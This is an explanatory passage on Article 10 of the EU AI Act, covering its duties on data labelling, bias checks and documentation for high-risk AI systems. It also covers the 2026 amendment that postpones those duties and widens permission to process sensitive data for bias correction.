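For some AI systems, checking the labels will become a legal duty. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems trained on data to manage how they prepare that data, expressly including annotation, labelling and aggregation. Providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Providers must also describe the labelling procedure in their technical documentation where relevant.

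The Act does not say how many raters a provider needs or which groups they should come from. "Free of errors" is also easier to apply to a bank balance than to a judgement of offensiveness, which may have no single correct label. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and decisions about public benefits, so a new welfare model like Rotterdam's would fall under these rules. An ordinary comment filter or chatbot is generally not high-risk.

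These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The amendment also widens the permission to use sensitive personal data. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, both providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) may process such data, but only to detect and correct bias. This could help a welfare office check whether its model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others. It is less clear whether a developer could rely on this permission to record the ethnicity or religion of raters.

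Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to spell out how providers can comply. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, the law will presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding duties. How closely providers must examine their raters may therefore depend more on those standards than on the wording of the Act.
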